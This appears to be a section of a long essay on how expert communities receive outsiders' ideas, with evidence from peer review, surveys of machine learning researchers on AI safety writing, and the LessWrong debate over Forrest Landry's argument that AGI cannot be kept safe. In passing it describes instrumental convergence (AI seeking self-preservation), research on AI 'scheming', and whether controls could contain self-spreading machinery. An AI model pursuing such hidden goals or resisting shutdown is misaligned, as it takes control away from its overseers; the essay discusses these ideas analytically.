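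Difficult language probably had little to do with this. The two groups wrote about similar changes in the blood, which is how Swanson could connect them, but someone searching for "Raynaud" had no reason to open a paper about fish oil. The case is good evidence that searches can miss valuable work, though a single success can't show how often that happens. It also suggests that outsiders whose theory closely resembles one in another field can easily make their work easier to find by putting that field's usual terms in the title, abstract or keywords. *Title, abstract and keywords*, a guide for authors, recommends common terms for the same reason.

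### "Neural networks" out of fashion and back

In AI research, the term "neural networks" once seemed to hurt a paper's chances of acceptance. Neural networks are programs that learn by adjusting the strength of connections between many simple units. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt wrote in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003) that the method had fallen out of favour. They recalled that in 2000 the organisers of the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NIPS) had pointed out that submissions with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted. Submissions whose titles mentioned support vector machines, Bayesian networks or variational methods, all rival approaches at the time, did better.

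Simard and colleagues gave no figures for the correlation, so their account doesn't show how large it was. The correlation may have arisen because reviewers marked papers down for using an unfashionable phrase, or because the neural-network papers were weaker that year. Comparing titles can't distinguish these explanations, because the phrase describes the method as well as signalling the author's allegiance. A better test would compare neural-network papers that used the phrase in their titles with equally good ones that didn't.

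Everyone reviewing for NIPS in 2000 knew what a neural network was, so nobody rejected a paper because the term confused them. If the term did harm, it was because reviewers inferred from it which camp the author belonged to.

In the 2003 paper, Simard and colleagues trained a neural network to read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of images. It misread 0.4% of the 10,000 test images, or about 40, against about 60 for the best support vector machine they listed. As far as they knew, nobody had beaten their result. They blamed the slowdown in research partly on a belief that neural networks needed "arcane black magic" to work well, and they offered a simple recipe in response.

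According to a statistics text quoted in Cook's *The big deal about neural networks* (2016), newer inventions pushed neural networks aside in the mid-1990s, and the method came back forcefully after 2010 as "deep learning". MIT News likewise calls deep learning a new name for neural networks, which had gone in and out of fashion for more than 70 years.

Other evidence suggests that results did more than a new name to revive neural networks. Vincent-Lamarre and Larivière (2019), in *Textual analysis of artificial intelligence manuscripts reveals features associated with peer review*, analysed 12,364 AI manuscripts, most of them posted between 2007 and 2017. By then, words with the stem "neural" predicted acceptance, as did those with "learn", "gradient" and "train". If people had accepted neural networks only under another name, the old word should still have been a liability. The 2012 paper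 that Vincent-Lamarre and Larivière cite for the breakthrough behind the deep learning revolution also kept the old term, adding "deep" to it in the title phrase "deep convolutional neural networks".

Computing power had also increased. Simard and colleagues estimated that hardware in 2003 was about 30 times faster than in comparable experiments eight years earlier, and according to the text Cook quotes, much of the method's success came from the scale of the problems it could solve. Renaming the method couldn't have provided that speed or scale. The name may still have helped between 2003 and 2010, when the results were good but not yet overwhelming and supporters needed people to reconsider the method, but nobody seems to have measured whether it did.

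By the time of Vincent-Lamarre and Larivière's study, "logic", "rule", "knowledge" and "fuzzy" had become the words that predicted rejection. These words belong to an older tradition of AI that builds explicit rules and representations of knowledge. Reviewers may have been prejudiced against that tradition, or they may have wanted high scores on standard tests, where its methods did worse. The same ambiguity existed in 2000, when different methods were out of favour.

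Vincent-Lamarre and Larivière also found that accepted manuscripts contained more AI jargon and were harder to read by standard formulas. The largest difference was in introductions by authors outside the United States. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected manuscript from that group, the accepted one would have the larger share of jargon about 61% of the time, assuming bell-shaped distributions. For American manuscripts the figure would be about 55%, and 50% would mean no difference.

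Their list of jargon came from three online glossaries: a Google glossary of machine learning, a glossary of deep learning and Wikipedia's glossary of AI. A paper on neural networks would therefore score high for jargon partly because of its topic. They also had to infer whether most manuscripts were accepted by checking whether a preprint later appeared at a conference. The result is weak evidence that difficult language helps, but it counts against the idea that technical terms generally harm a paper inside the field that uses them.

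### A meaningless equation

Bad work can also benefit from looking familiar. Kimmo Eriksson, a mathematician who had moved into social science, suspected that people in his new field were too impressed by mathematics. For *The nonsense math effect* (2012), he recruited 200 Americans through an online job market. All reported having a postgraduate degree, usually a master's, and experience reading research reports.

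Each person rated two abstracts from respected journals on a scale from 0 to 100. One was about food-sharing among foragers, and the other was about how a criminal record affects finding work. Eriksson added a sentence to one of the two, chosen at random, presenting a mathematical model of "sequential effects" with an equation. He had adapted the sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and it made no sense in either abstract.

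The abstract with the equation scored 4.7 points higher on average. The effect depended on the readers' training:

| Field of degree | People | Average gain from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

The first two figures could be due to chance. More experience reading research didn't reduce the equation's effect, which was at least as large among participants who had read over 100 reports as among those who had read 10 to 100.

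The participants were paid 50 cents for about five minutes' work, so expert reviewers might be more careful. The added sentence also said in plain English that the researchers had developed a model, and some participants may have given credit for that claim rather than for the symbols. Even so, the experiment shows that a passage people can't understand may raise their opinion of a piece. People respect mathematics even when they can't follow it. A self-taught theorist's private terms are just as opaque but lack that reputation, so they'd probably have a different effect, though Eriksson didn't test this.

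His result also shows a weakness in filtering papers by vocabulary. Bad authors can use accepted terms and equations as easily as good ones, and the readers least able to check whether they are used correctly are the most impressed by them.

### Does the vocabulary cause the neglect?

Only Eriksson's experiment assigned wording at random, and he added a sentence instead of replacing familiar terms with unfamiliar ones. The rest of the evidence on jargon is correlational, as both Lucy and colleagues and Vincent-Lamarre and Larivière say of their own work.

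Besides narrow topics, the correlation has two other good explanations. People who use a field's standard terms have usually read its literature, and they may write better papers for that reason. If so, an outsider who switched to those terms would gain much less than the correlation suggests. Causation can also run the other way, since terms often become standard because the papers that introduced them were successful. People learned many machine learning terms from heavily cited work.

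Technical terms are also useful to the people who share them. A mathematician who writes "compact" saves her colleagues a paragraph of explanation, but the same word is an obstacle to readers who don't know it. This would explain why specialised words in mathematics go with more citations overall but a narrower range of citing fields. For an outsider, then, the number of technical terms matters less than whether the intended readers use them. A writer who keeps LessWrong's vocabulary in a paper for statisticians makes it harder for them to read without saving them any explanation.

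Researchers could test this directly by writing two versions of one abstract that make the same claim, one in the field's terms and one in the author's, and sending each person a random version with an invitation to read the paper. If 30% accepted after seeing the field's terms and 25% after seeing the author's, the researchers would need about 1,250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A study of that size is feasible, since the journal editor who tested the effect of a Nobel laureate's name invited 3,299 people. Surveys that show machine learning researchers different pieces of writing on AI safety come closer to answering the question than citation counts do, but the pieces differ in their arguments as well as their words.

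## How do machine learning researchers react to writing on AI safety?

Few people have asked machine learning researchers directly what they think of writing on AI safety. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022) describes a small pilot that did. Gates and Burns randomly selected authors from three leading machine learning conferences of 2021 (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) and had them rate introductory material as part of a longer paid survey. Each reading got 28 to 30 ratings.

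Each participant went through all the items, which took about three and a half hours by the suggested timings. They rated each item from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

Four of the eight rated items were by established AI researchers: Jacob Steinhardt, Sam Bowman, John Schulman and Stuart Russell. Another was by Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had founded the Alignment Research Center. Two were by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, who worked for Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety. The last was a talk by Gates about interviews with AI researchers. Respondents also saw three pages of forecasts about AI but did not rate them.

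| Overall place | Reading | Liked | Agreed with | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steinhardt, "More Is Different for AI" (2022), introduction and first three posts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Gates, "Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI" (2022), talk | 2 | 2–5 | 2 |
| 3 | Bowman, "Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns" (2022) | 3–5 | 2–5 | 3 |
| 4 | Schulman, "Frequent arguments about alignment" (2021) | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
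| 5 | Russell, "Of Myths and Moonshine" (2014) | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
| 6 | Christiano, "Current work in AI Alignment" (2019), talk | 6–7 | no place given | 4–7 |
| 7 | Cotra, "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning" (2021) | 6–7 | last two | 4–7 |
| 8 | Carlsmith, "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI" (2021), talk | 8 | last two | 8 |

Where the table gives a range, Gates and Burns treated those readings as roughly level. They published these rank orders and put the scores in an appendix. One reader calculated that Steinhardt averaged 5.7 for liking and Gates 5.4, each with a standard error of 0.2, and that a gap at least this large would turn up 29% of the time even if people liked the two equally. That percentage is only a rough guide, because the calculation treats the scores as coming from two separate groups, although the same people gave both. Differences between neighbouring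 places in the table probably mean little. The top and bottom places are more reliable, since Steinhardt came first on all three questions and Carlsmith came last or joint last.

In written comments, several respondents said they wanted to hear from AI researchers and disliked philosophical approaches. They objected to the emphasis on fear and existential risk, the danger that AI could cause human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. They asked for realism instead of speculation, and for empirical evidence.

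Gates and Burns noted that effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement that funds much of AI safety, tend to like the pieces by Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith. They concluded that writing that appeals to effective altruists may not work for machine learning researchers. They called for more short technical primers and published papers.

### What the respondents were reacting to

Respondents could see who had written each piece. One reader suspected that this explained many of the complaints, because people tend to call a claim deep when they respect the speaker and "speculative" when they don't. The reader proposed giving people the same texts with the names swapped, so that Cotra's essay was credited to a respected machine learning researcher. Gates agreed that status mattered but doubted there would be enough time, money or access to researchers to run the test.

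Such a test would need about 75 readers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point effect of the name. This assumes that individual scores typically vary by about 1.1 points, which is what a standard error of 0.2 with about 29 people implies. The experiments with authors' names in peer review suggest that there may well be an effect. But swapping names would measure only the effect of status. To measure the effect of wording, someone would also have to write Cotra's argument in two styles and keep the name the same.

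The readings also made different claims. Steinhardt's posts say little about existential risk, while Cotra and Carlsmith argue directly that AI poses one. One reader pointed out that a text could have won without mentioning AI risk. Another guessed that a typical researcher would enjoy Steinhardt and carry on as before, whereas someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn that alignment research exists and why people worry. A third thought that respondents objected to the content rather than its presentation. Respondents may have found the arguments weak, and a reader on the EA Forum warned against assuming that the arguments were right and only the framing needed work.

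Gates's talk is an exception, because Gates is not an AI researcher and the whole talk is about alignment and existential risk. Its second place suggests that neither an outsider's name nor an alarming subject is enough to make researchers dislike a piece. It may have helped that the talk was also about what machine learning researchers themselves think. Respondents probably knew that Gates was running the survey and hadn't yet paid them, although Gates thought they criticised the talk as freely as the other pieces.

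Everyone read the material in the same order. The three least-liked items came in a row in the middle, right after Steinhardt, so contrast with Steinhardt or fatigue may have lowered their scores. Fatigue can't fully explain the low scores, since Gates's talk came next and did well.

The pilot paid 28 researchers to read the eight texts, so it measured their opinions of the texts but not whether they would normally have opened them. This matters most for the question of whether researchers read outsiders' work at all. Some of the texts might have done much better or worse in an ordinary inbox.

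### Who knows the terms?

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people on how well AI experts know the safety community's concepts. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, along with about 100 doctoral students and a few personal contacts, and about 10% responded. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship on AI risk that also funded the survey. People interested in the subject were probably more likely to respond, so true familiarity may be lower than in the results.

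The survey asked about the alignment problem and three more specialised terms from AI safety:

- Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people.
- Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on.
- Coherent extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed.

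For comparison, Field also asked about machine learning terms, including two advanced ones from statistics. Respondents chose from five answers: "never heard of it", "heard of it", "know a little", "know a fair amount" and "know it well".

| Term | Never heard of it or only heard of it | The same, academics only | Know it well or a fair amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | 33% | 30% | 47% |
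| Scalable oversight | 58% | 63% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 70% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 80% | 8% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | 43% | 26% | not given |
| Markov random fields | 41% | 44% | not given |

The survey's abstract misleadingly states that only 21% of experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew it well or a fair amount. In total, 37% knew at least a little about it, and the other 63% combines those who had never heard of it with an unknown number who had only heard of it. The same caution applies to the 8% figure for coherent extrapolated volition.

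Even on the correct measure, most academics in the sample knew next to nothing about instrumental convergence. But specialists often don't know each other's terms. More than four in ten of the academics knew next to nothing about Markov random fields, a standard topic in machine learning textbooks.

At least 14% of respondents to Field's survey accepted the idea behind instrumental convergence without knowing the term. Field asked whether drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI, and 51% agreed, but at most 37% knew even a little about the term. The question's plain wording was enough to convey the claim to respondents who agreed without knowing the term.

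### Does learning the terms change minds?

People who knew the terms tended to worry more. The better someone knew instrumental convergence, the less likely they were to agree that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The gap was wider for scalable oversight. Of those who knew it well or a fair amount, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of everyone else.

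Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The data fit that explanation, but they fit at least as well with scepticism being the reason people haven't read the research. Someone who already fears AI has more reason to read about scalable oversight than someone who thinks the danger is far-fetched. Friends or an employer could also have made someone worried and taught them the terms.

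The safety researchers also account for part of the gap. The percentages and averages for this group imply that it had only seven or eight people. Their average agreement with the statement about turning AI off was 1.29 out of 5, too low for any of them to have agreed. About 26 people in the survey knew the term "scalable oversight" well or fairly well, and about four of them agreed with the statement. If all the safety researchers knew the term, roughly 21% of the other people who knew it agreed, compared with 41% of those who didn't. The remaining gap of about 20 points could be due to chance in a group this small.

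In a small experiment within the survey, each respondent rated nine statements about AI, read one of four short texts chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. The texts were Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine", an essay by Bill Joy on the dangers of several technologies, a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner and, as a baseline, a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly, but the data were too weak to show that any text had an effect. Respondents found Russell's text the most plausible. One respondent complained that the assigned text had "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Respondents in the pilot had made similar complaints.

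Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each text, so the survey could have missed a moderate effect. The survey also didn't teach anyone the technical terms. In a fair test, a random half of a group of researchers would get an explanation of instrumental convergence, and the other half would get something equally long on another subject. The two halves' views would then be compared some months later.

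A longer conversation may influence researchers more than a five-minute reading. The talk in the pilot was based on interviews in which Gates put arguments about AI risk to 97 AI researchers in early 2022. Five or six months later, 51% reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said the interview had led them to do something new at work. The study had no comparison group, and some participants may have wanted to please an interviewer they liked.

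### A hundred conversations

While studying in Tübingen, Germany, Marius Hobbhahn, who later ran Apollo Research, tried explaining AI safety to academics in person. *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022) describes between 100 and 200 of these conversations, most of them with doctoral students, ranging from brief chats beside a poster to invited talks.

Some people took "AI safety" to mean fairness, self-driving cars or medical AI, so he usually had to explain that he meant the narrower problem of alignment. Roytburg and Miller point to a similar difficulty with "alignment", which different subfields use with different motives and scope. Listeners also found deliberate misuse, such as government surveillance, much more plausible than accidental harm from a powerful system. Many felt that AI is just a tool that does what people want, a view that 37%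 of Field's respondents later endorsed for future systems.

Reactions varied with career stage. Bachelor's and master's students were often the most receptive. Doctoral students could follow the technical argument and were mostly interested, but many had committed to another topic and knew that switching could hurt their chances of publishing. Postdoctoral researchers and professors were the most dismissive. Hobbhahn thought this might be because they were established in their fields, because he was junior to them, or because they remembered earlier hype. He warned that he had spoken to only a handful of professors and that some of them were intrigued.

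When he began with extinction, people suspected him of seeking attention or of using huge stakes to make up for a weak argument. They were more interested when he began with a technical problem, such as that nobody can see how a trained system reaches its decisions, or that it may behave unpredictably in situations unlike its training. The two openings differed in their claims as well as their vocabulary, because a listener can accept that current systems are hard to understand without believing that future ones could kill everyone.

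Hobbhahn also found that detailed versions of Cotra's argument usually worked well in conversation, where he could answer questions and adjust his explanation, although her essay came second to last in the pilot. People also tend to be more polite to someone standing beside a poster than they are in a survey, and only Hobbhahn judged how his conversations had gone.

He observed that doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers tended not to take a blog post seriously but did take a paper seriously, even an arXiv preprint. They were responding to the format, which anyone can imitate, before any reviewer had checked the work. People who agreed that the problem was serious still rarely changed what they did, and some preferred to redescribe their existing research to make it sound like safety work.

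### Reception in 2025 and 2026

The pilot and Hobbhahn's conversations took place before AI systems such as ChatGPT became widely known, and attitudes have changed since. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* reports that over 70% of AI researchers in a large survey wanted safety research to have higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. The survey took place in autumn 2023, so that figure is now three years old.

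Students have shown their interest in AI safety by applying to the MATS programme, which pairs newcomers to the field with mentors. Transformer reported in late 2025 that applications had grown about twentyfold in three years. Some students may have applied for the career prospects, but that also suggests they no longer see safety work as a professional risk.

The best recent evidence on more senior researchers comes from interviews that Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) conducted in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Of the 25 leading researchers they interviewed at universities and AI companies, 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that this automation would lead to explosive growth. Twenty-five prominent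 people can't represent a field of many thousands, but the academics among them were willing to discuss the subject even though they disputed this particular forecast.

"Intelligence explosion", meaning a runaway process in which AI systems build ever better AI systems, was for years associated with MIRI and LessWrong. In September 2026 the phrase appeared in the title of a paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, three of the most honoured scientists in machine learning, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Readers who would once have taken the phrase as a sign of an outsider now see these researchers using it. That may help unknown writers who use it too, though the names may reassure readers more than the phrase does.

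Some distrust remains. According to Krueger, as reported in Transformer, some established academics regard LessWrong's writers as overconfident beginners because the site has endorsed poorly supported claims, such as that AI systems will be "rational agents". The article also describes a 2025 paper that criticises research on "scheming", the possibility that an AI system secretly pursues goals of its own. The paper compares this research to studies of ape language some 50 years ago, in which hopeful scientists read too much into the animals' behaviour. It warns that a small, close-knit group had written most of the scheming papers and might be seeing what it expected to see. But its writers took the risk seriously and wanted stronger evidence for it, and they had read the scheming papers closely enough to criticise their methods.

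## What happened when AI safety researchers were shown an outsider's theory?

The AI safety community also turns outsiders away. Forrest Landry, a philosopher with no standing in that community, argues that nobody can keep advanced AI safe in the long run. Remmelt Ellen, who ran research programmes within the community, has spent years asking its members to examine Landry's argument. The most revealing exchange was on LessWrong in the last days of December 2022.

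### The argument

Landry's theory concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means machinery that can maintain and extend itself without human workers. Its supporters call the theory "substrate needs convergence", the substrate being the material the machines are made of. According to *Substrate Needs Convergence*, the introduction to a later series of explanatory posts, evolutionary pressure would gradually push such machinery to expand until Earth became uninhabitable for biological life.

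In Ellen's explanations, the reasoning has roughly four steps:

1. Machines and people need different conditions. Hardware can exist and spread amid extreme temperatures, toxic chemicals and very little oxygen or water, all of which would kill people.
2. The parts of a self-sustaining machine system vary as it repairs, copies and redesigns them. Parts whose side effects help them persist become more common, whether or not anyone intended those effects.
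3. No control system inside the machinery can track all these effects, because the outside world is more complex than the control system.
4. Uncorrected effects build up and shift the environment towards what machines need, until people can no longer live in it.

Landry's theory differs from instrumental convergence, which starts from an AI's goals. In his theory, selection acts on the AI's parts, so even an AI that wanted to protect people could fail to do so. If he is right, alignment research can't make AGI safe, and the only safe course is not to build it.

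### Seven summaries

Ellen first read a draft by Landry about 16 months before writing about it in *Presumptive listening*, a LessWrong post. He disliked the ambiguous prose and Landry's confidence, but some of the points stuck with him. He kept putting the draft aside until a mutual contact, who also had doubts, encouraged him to summarise it.

Landry and Ellen then spoke for three hours. Some of Landry's answers made sense to Ellen, but others sounded "like a word salad", because he seemed to define his unfamiliar terms using one another. He also dismissed many of her follow-up questions as side issues.

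The terms come from a 517-page book of original philosophy, *An Immanent Metaphysics*. In a later discussion, a critic complained that Landry uses words such as "proof", "axiom" and "omniscient" in unusual senses. The critic had skimmed a 134-page version of the book and couldn't make sense of it. The critic then read about 50 pages of Landry's articles and found them reasonably coherent but oddly worded and far too confident.

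Ellen wrote seven summaries of the argument, but each needed a lot of one-to-one clarification before a few patient people could follow it. He told LessWrong's readers not to expect a short, precise and intuitive summary, and advised them to spend months on the argument, as he had.

By then Ellen had come to find Landry's methods sensible, and he attributed his early discomfort to unfamiliarity. He may be right, but months of using a private vocabulary can also make it feel natural without making the argument better. Someone deciding whether to spend months learning it can't tell from outside which happened to him.

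### What Christiano read and why he stopped

Paul Christiano, whose talk on alignment was in the pilot survey, replied to Ellen's post. He had followed the links for the claim that AI safety is impossible to one essay by Landry. The essay compared Landry's method to Galois theory, which explains why no formula built from arithmetic and roots can solve every equation of the fifth degree. Christiano knew the theory and wrote that he was "very much in the market" for a similar argument about alignment. He added that he had read the essay only lightly and did not intend to go deeper.

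Several of Christiano's objections concerned presentation. Landry had written that it was 100% possible to know that safe AGI was 100% impossible. Christiano thought this would be an exaggeration even about perpetual motion machines, where the case for impossibility is much stronger. He also objected that Landry appealed to Galois and Gödel, as many cranks do, and called an informal argument a proof. Landry also relied on an "IM triple", a term Christiano couldn't find explained in the essay or through Google. "IM" presumably stands for the title of Landry's book, so readers of the essay would have needed the book to understand the term.

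Other objections were about the theory's substance. Landry argued that nobody can fully predict what a self-changing AI will do in a complicated world. Christiano answered that the same is true of having a child, and that he saw no step in the essay that distinguished the two cases. His objection resembles one of Aaronson's tests for mathematical claims, which is to ask whether the method would also prove something false.

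Landry had also invoked the halting problem and Rice's theorem. These results show that no single procedure can correctly predict the behaviour of every program. Engineers can still design a particular program whose behaviour they can check. Christiano called the results "at best an allegory" for Landry's argument and found no mathematics in the essay connecting the two.

He concluded that "the entire scientific community would probably consider this writing to be crankery". He added that this might reflect a blind spot among scientists, but that the next step was probably a clearer explanation.

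Christiano was entitled to stop reading, and his reasons were specific enough for Landry to answer. But his conclusion went beyond the one essay he had read. Reading it could justify a judgement about that essay, but gave him little basis for predicting how scientists would receive a better account of the theory. He did write "this writing" and not "this theory", but the word "crankery" made the difference easy to miss.

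Another commenter challenged Christiano over the word "proof", arguing that cranks don't use it unusually often, so its appearance is no evidence of crankery. Neither offered figures. Christiano replied that people reasonably use "proof" for arguments they expect to be able to turn into proofs, but that Landry's essay was an entirely different kind of thing. He later said the wording was not his main reason for dismissing the essay, and asked for a link to the explicit proof if there was one.

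### Ellen and Landry reply

Ellen responded directly to the comparison between AGI and a child. He argued that a child's body needs the same air, water and temperatures as everyone else's, whereas AGI hardware can persist and spread in conditions that kill people. These few sentences made the first step of the theory clear and gave Christiano a definite claim to dispute, though they didn't establish the later steps.

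Most of Ellen's long reply was about how Christiano had judged the essay. He accused Christiano of acting as a gatekeeper based on first impressions, and he complained of a double standard. Christiano had once written that he felt it should be possible to avoid the worst kinds of misalignment, and the community had accepted this without demanding a proof. Ellen thought anyone willing to build AGI should have to show that it would stay safe.

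He had a point about the burden of proof, since not knowing whether AGI can be kept safe is a poor reason to build it. But Christiano had presented his view as a hunch to guide research, while Landry had claimed certainty, which requires much stronger support.

Ellen imagined Gödel publishing only an outline of his incompleteness theorem and being dismissed as a crank. Landry thought that even if Gödel's actual proof first appeared today, people wouldn't have the patience for its unfamiliar methods. But Gödel's proof was about a formal system other logicians already knew, so they could check it line by line.

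Landry also explained that he had included the "100%" phrase on purpose, as "spice". He expected it to provoke people who cared more about social signals than about reasoning, which would help him identify them. This is also a filter, and it probably wrongly screens out many people who do care about reasoning. Careful mathematicians are trained to distrust exaggerated certainty, so the phrase was likely to drive away some of the people best able to check his argument.

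### Explaining the rejection by bias

Reactive devaluation means rating an idea lower because of its source. *Reactive devaluation* (Remmelt, 2022), a short post that Ellen published under his first name, applies the term to proposals that people devalue only because they seem to come from an adversary. The post warns that experts receive so many poor messages from outside their group that they are especially likely to discard a good one. It is part of the series *Bias in Evaluating AGI X-Risks*, which Ellen adapted from an essay by Landry. Ellen said the text dated from 2015 and so was not about Christiano, but he thought it fitted the exchange well.

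In the comments, Ellen added more biases, including the bandwagon effect (believing something because many others do), belief bias (judging an argument by whether its conclusion seems believable), status quo bias and reactance (resistance to being told what to do). He also reported that he and Landry had talked individually to dozens of AI safety people, most of whom were immediately sceptical and then found reasons not to continue.

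Some of these biases may well have affected how the essay was read. The peer review experiments show that an author's name can change how people rate an identical text. But Landry was more a stranger than an adversary, and Christiano objected mostly to the text itself, including an undefined term that a famous name would not have made clearer. Nobody seems to have tested reactions to the essay under a respected name, as a reader of the pilot survey proposed doing with Cotra's essay.

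Not everyone rejected the work because of where it came from. Ellen reported that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given $170,000 for Landry's formal reasoning. Anders Sandberg, a former colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, spent six hours discussing the argument. The grant and the discussion are evidence against the idea that the community simply shut Landry out, though they don't show that the theory is right.

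Gregory Lewis gave the strongest reply in a 31 December comment on the EA Forum version of Remmelt's post. He pointed out that people who believe they are right can easily find reasons why others disagree. A list of biases can't help anyone decide whether Landry's theory is a great advance or worthless, because bias in the community might explain why the theory is neglected if it is right, while bias in Landry and Ellen might explain why they are so confident in it if it is wrong.

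An expert's quick dismissal makes an outsider's theory somewhat less likely to be true, but is far from refuting it. Suppose that one outsider theory in 200 is sound, and that experts quickly dismiss 60% of the sound ones and 95% of the unsound ones. A dismissal then lowers the chance that a theory is sound from one in 200 to about one in 316. It would raise that chance only if experts dismissed sound theories more often than unsound ones, and Ellen gave no reason to think they do.

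Lewis also argued that outsiders largely have to accept the bar an expert community sets, because experts seldom lower it when the people they exclude complain. He said that someone who wants experts' attention has to meet the bar even if it is unfair. He compared Ellen's approach to "rowing with the ref" (arguing with the referee) while keeping the substance of the argument out of sight.

This advice seems sound, but it doesn't show that readers' standards are right. Readers can and should still test their own filters, even when an author uses bad tactics.

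Finally, Lewis argued that asking people to study for a long time before showing them the substance is a bad sign. Some sound theories take months to understand, so the request doesn't prove that a theory is unsound. But people with unsound theories can ask for the same thing, and a researcher can't spend months on every such theory. Ellen replied that he and Landry would present the substance gradually, because people needed time to agree on definitions. Elsewhere in the discussion, he said that researchers tended to jump straight to judging whether they believed the conclusion, and that mathematicians would not easily follow Landry's analytical language.

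### A piece small enough to check

To resolve this deadlock, a reader of *Reactive devaluation* on LessWrong asked for a simulation with many interacting agents that demonstrated the effect Landry predicted. People could run it and see whether the effect appeared, and the remaining dispute would be about whether the simulation resembled the real world. If it didn't, Landry and Ellen could revise it. Ellen answered that the theory was not really about such simulations, and that Landry distinguished between what one can estimate and what follows by logic. Ellen gave one step of the argument as an example that people could put in either category. The reader replied that this step was a factual claim, which logic alone couldn't settle, and that Ellen needed to cite evidence for it.

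Even a model of one line could have helped. As an invented example, suppose a machine system contains N parts with a harmful side effect that helps them spread. In each generation these parts multiply by 1 + s, the controls remove a fraction c of them, and u new ones appear:

N in the next generation = N(1 + s)(1 − c) + u

If s is 10%, the harmful parts multiply without limit only when the controls remove fewer than about 9% of them per generation. If the controls remove 20%, the number levels off at about eight times u. Selection alone therefore doesn't lead to extinction. Landry's conclusion also requires that the controls keep missing some harmful effects. If they miss one kind completely, a single part of that kind multiplies to a million in about 145 generations.

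This toy model leaves out nearly everything about real machines and doesn't show whether Landry's theory is right. But a reader can check it in ten minutes, and it narrows a dispute over the word "impossible" to whether there must always be harmful effects that no control system can catch. Ellen has argued that there must be, because selection favours whatever escapes detection, and an engineer could dispute that argument without reading any metaphysics.

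### Later attempts

Ellen and others have restated the argument several times. After criticism, he and Landry began calling it "formal reasoning" instead of a "proof". *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI long term safety* summarizes one of Landry's dialogues for lay readers. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* starts from an assumption familiar to alignment researchers, that whatever an all-powerful AI intends will happen, and asks whether such an AI might still drift towards causing unsafe conditions. The series it belongs to asks readers to write down their objections, read the explanatory posts and then say where they still disagree.

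Landry also found a patient interviewer in Jim Rutt, a former chair of the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems. By Ellen's account, Rutt usually distrusts metaphysics but read Landry's book and invited him for a three-part interview. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 181*, an episode on AI risk, Rutt mentions the "fairly voluminous" amount Landry has written. Unlike a reader of the essay, Rutt could interrupt with questions, and he asks Landry to define "APS", a term he doesn't think he has heard before.

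The restatements drew better objections than the original essay did. One commenter on *The control problem*, Ellen's own account of the theory, found the outcome plausible but not logically necessary, since machines could use the rest of the solar system. Ellen replied that the commenter was thinking of what robots would decide, whereas the theory concerns selection that nobody decides on. On the EA Forum, another person argued that a well-aligned AI would foresee the danger and build successors with error correction good enough to almost always prevent corruption. Ellen answered that engineers can precisely define an error in a stored bit, but that what counts as an error becomes less and less clear at higher levels.

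The critic who had scanned Landry's book asked why failures should build up, since people and automated systems in semiconductor factories notice errors and fix them. Ellen replied that factories depend on human workers and suppliers, so a factory that harmed too many people could not keep running. AGI that needed no human labour would not have this restraint. That is a good answer about factories, but it shows only that one safeguard would disappear. The dispute is over whether the remaining controls would be enough, which Ellen himself posed as a question. The critic also doubted that anyone could be 99% confident in an evolutionary argument of this kind, given how often respected scientists have got such arguments wrong.

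Landry has also worked with Sandberg on a mathematical version. Ellen calls it the "hashiness" model, after hash functions, which scramble data so that a tiny change in the input gives a completely different output. The model is for studying how closely an AGI's lethal and harmless actions are mixed together, and whether a simpler control system could keep telling them apart.

The same critic read the research proposal for a paper by Landry and Sandberg and did not expect the paper to be crankery. The critic predicted a result similar to Rice's theorem, correct but with assumptions too strong to reveal much about real AI. Ellen described the work as still under way, so the critic had no finished paper to assess. Ellen later noted that the critic had stopped replying once the discussion reached the argument itself.

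## How have mathematics and the sciences received outsider ideas?

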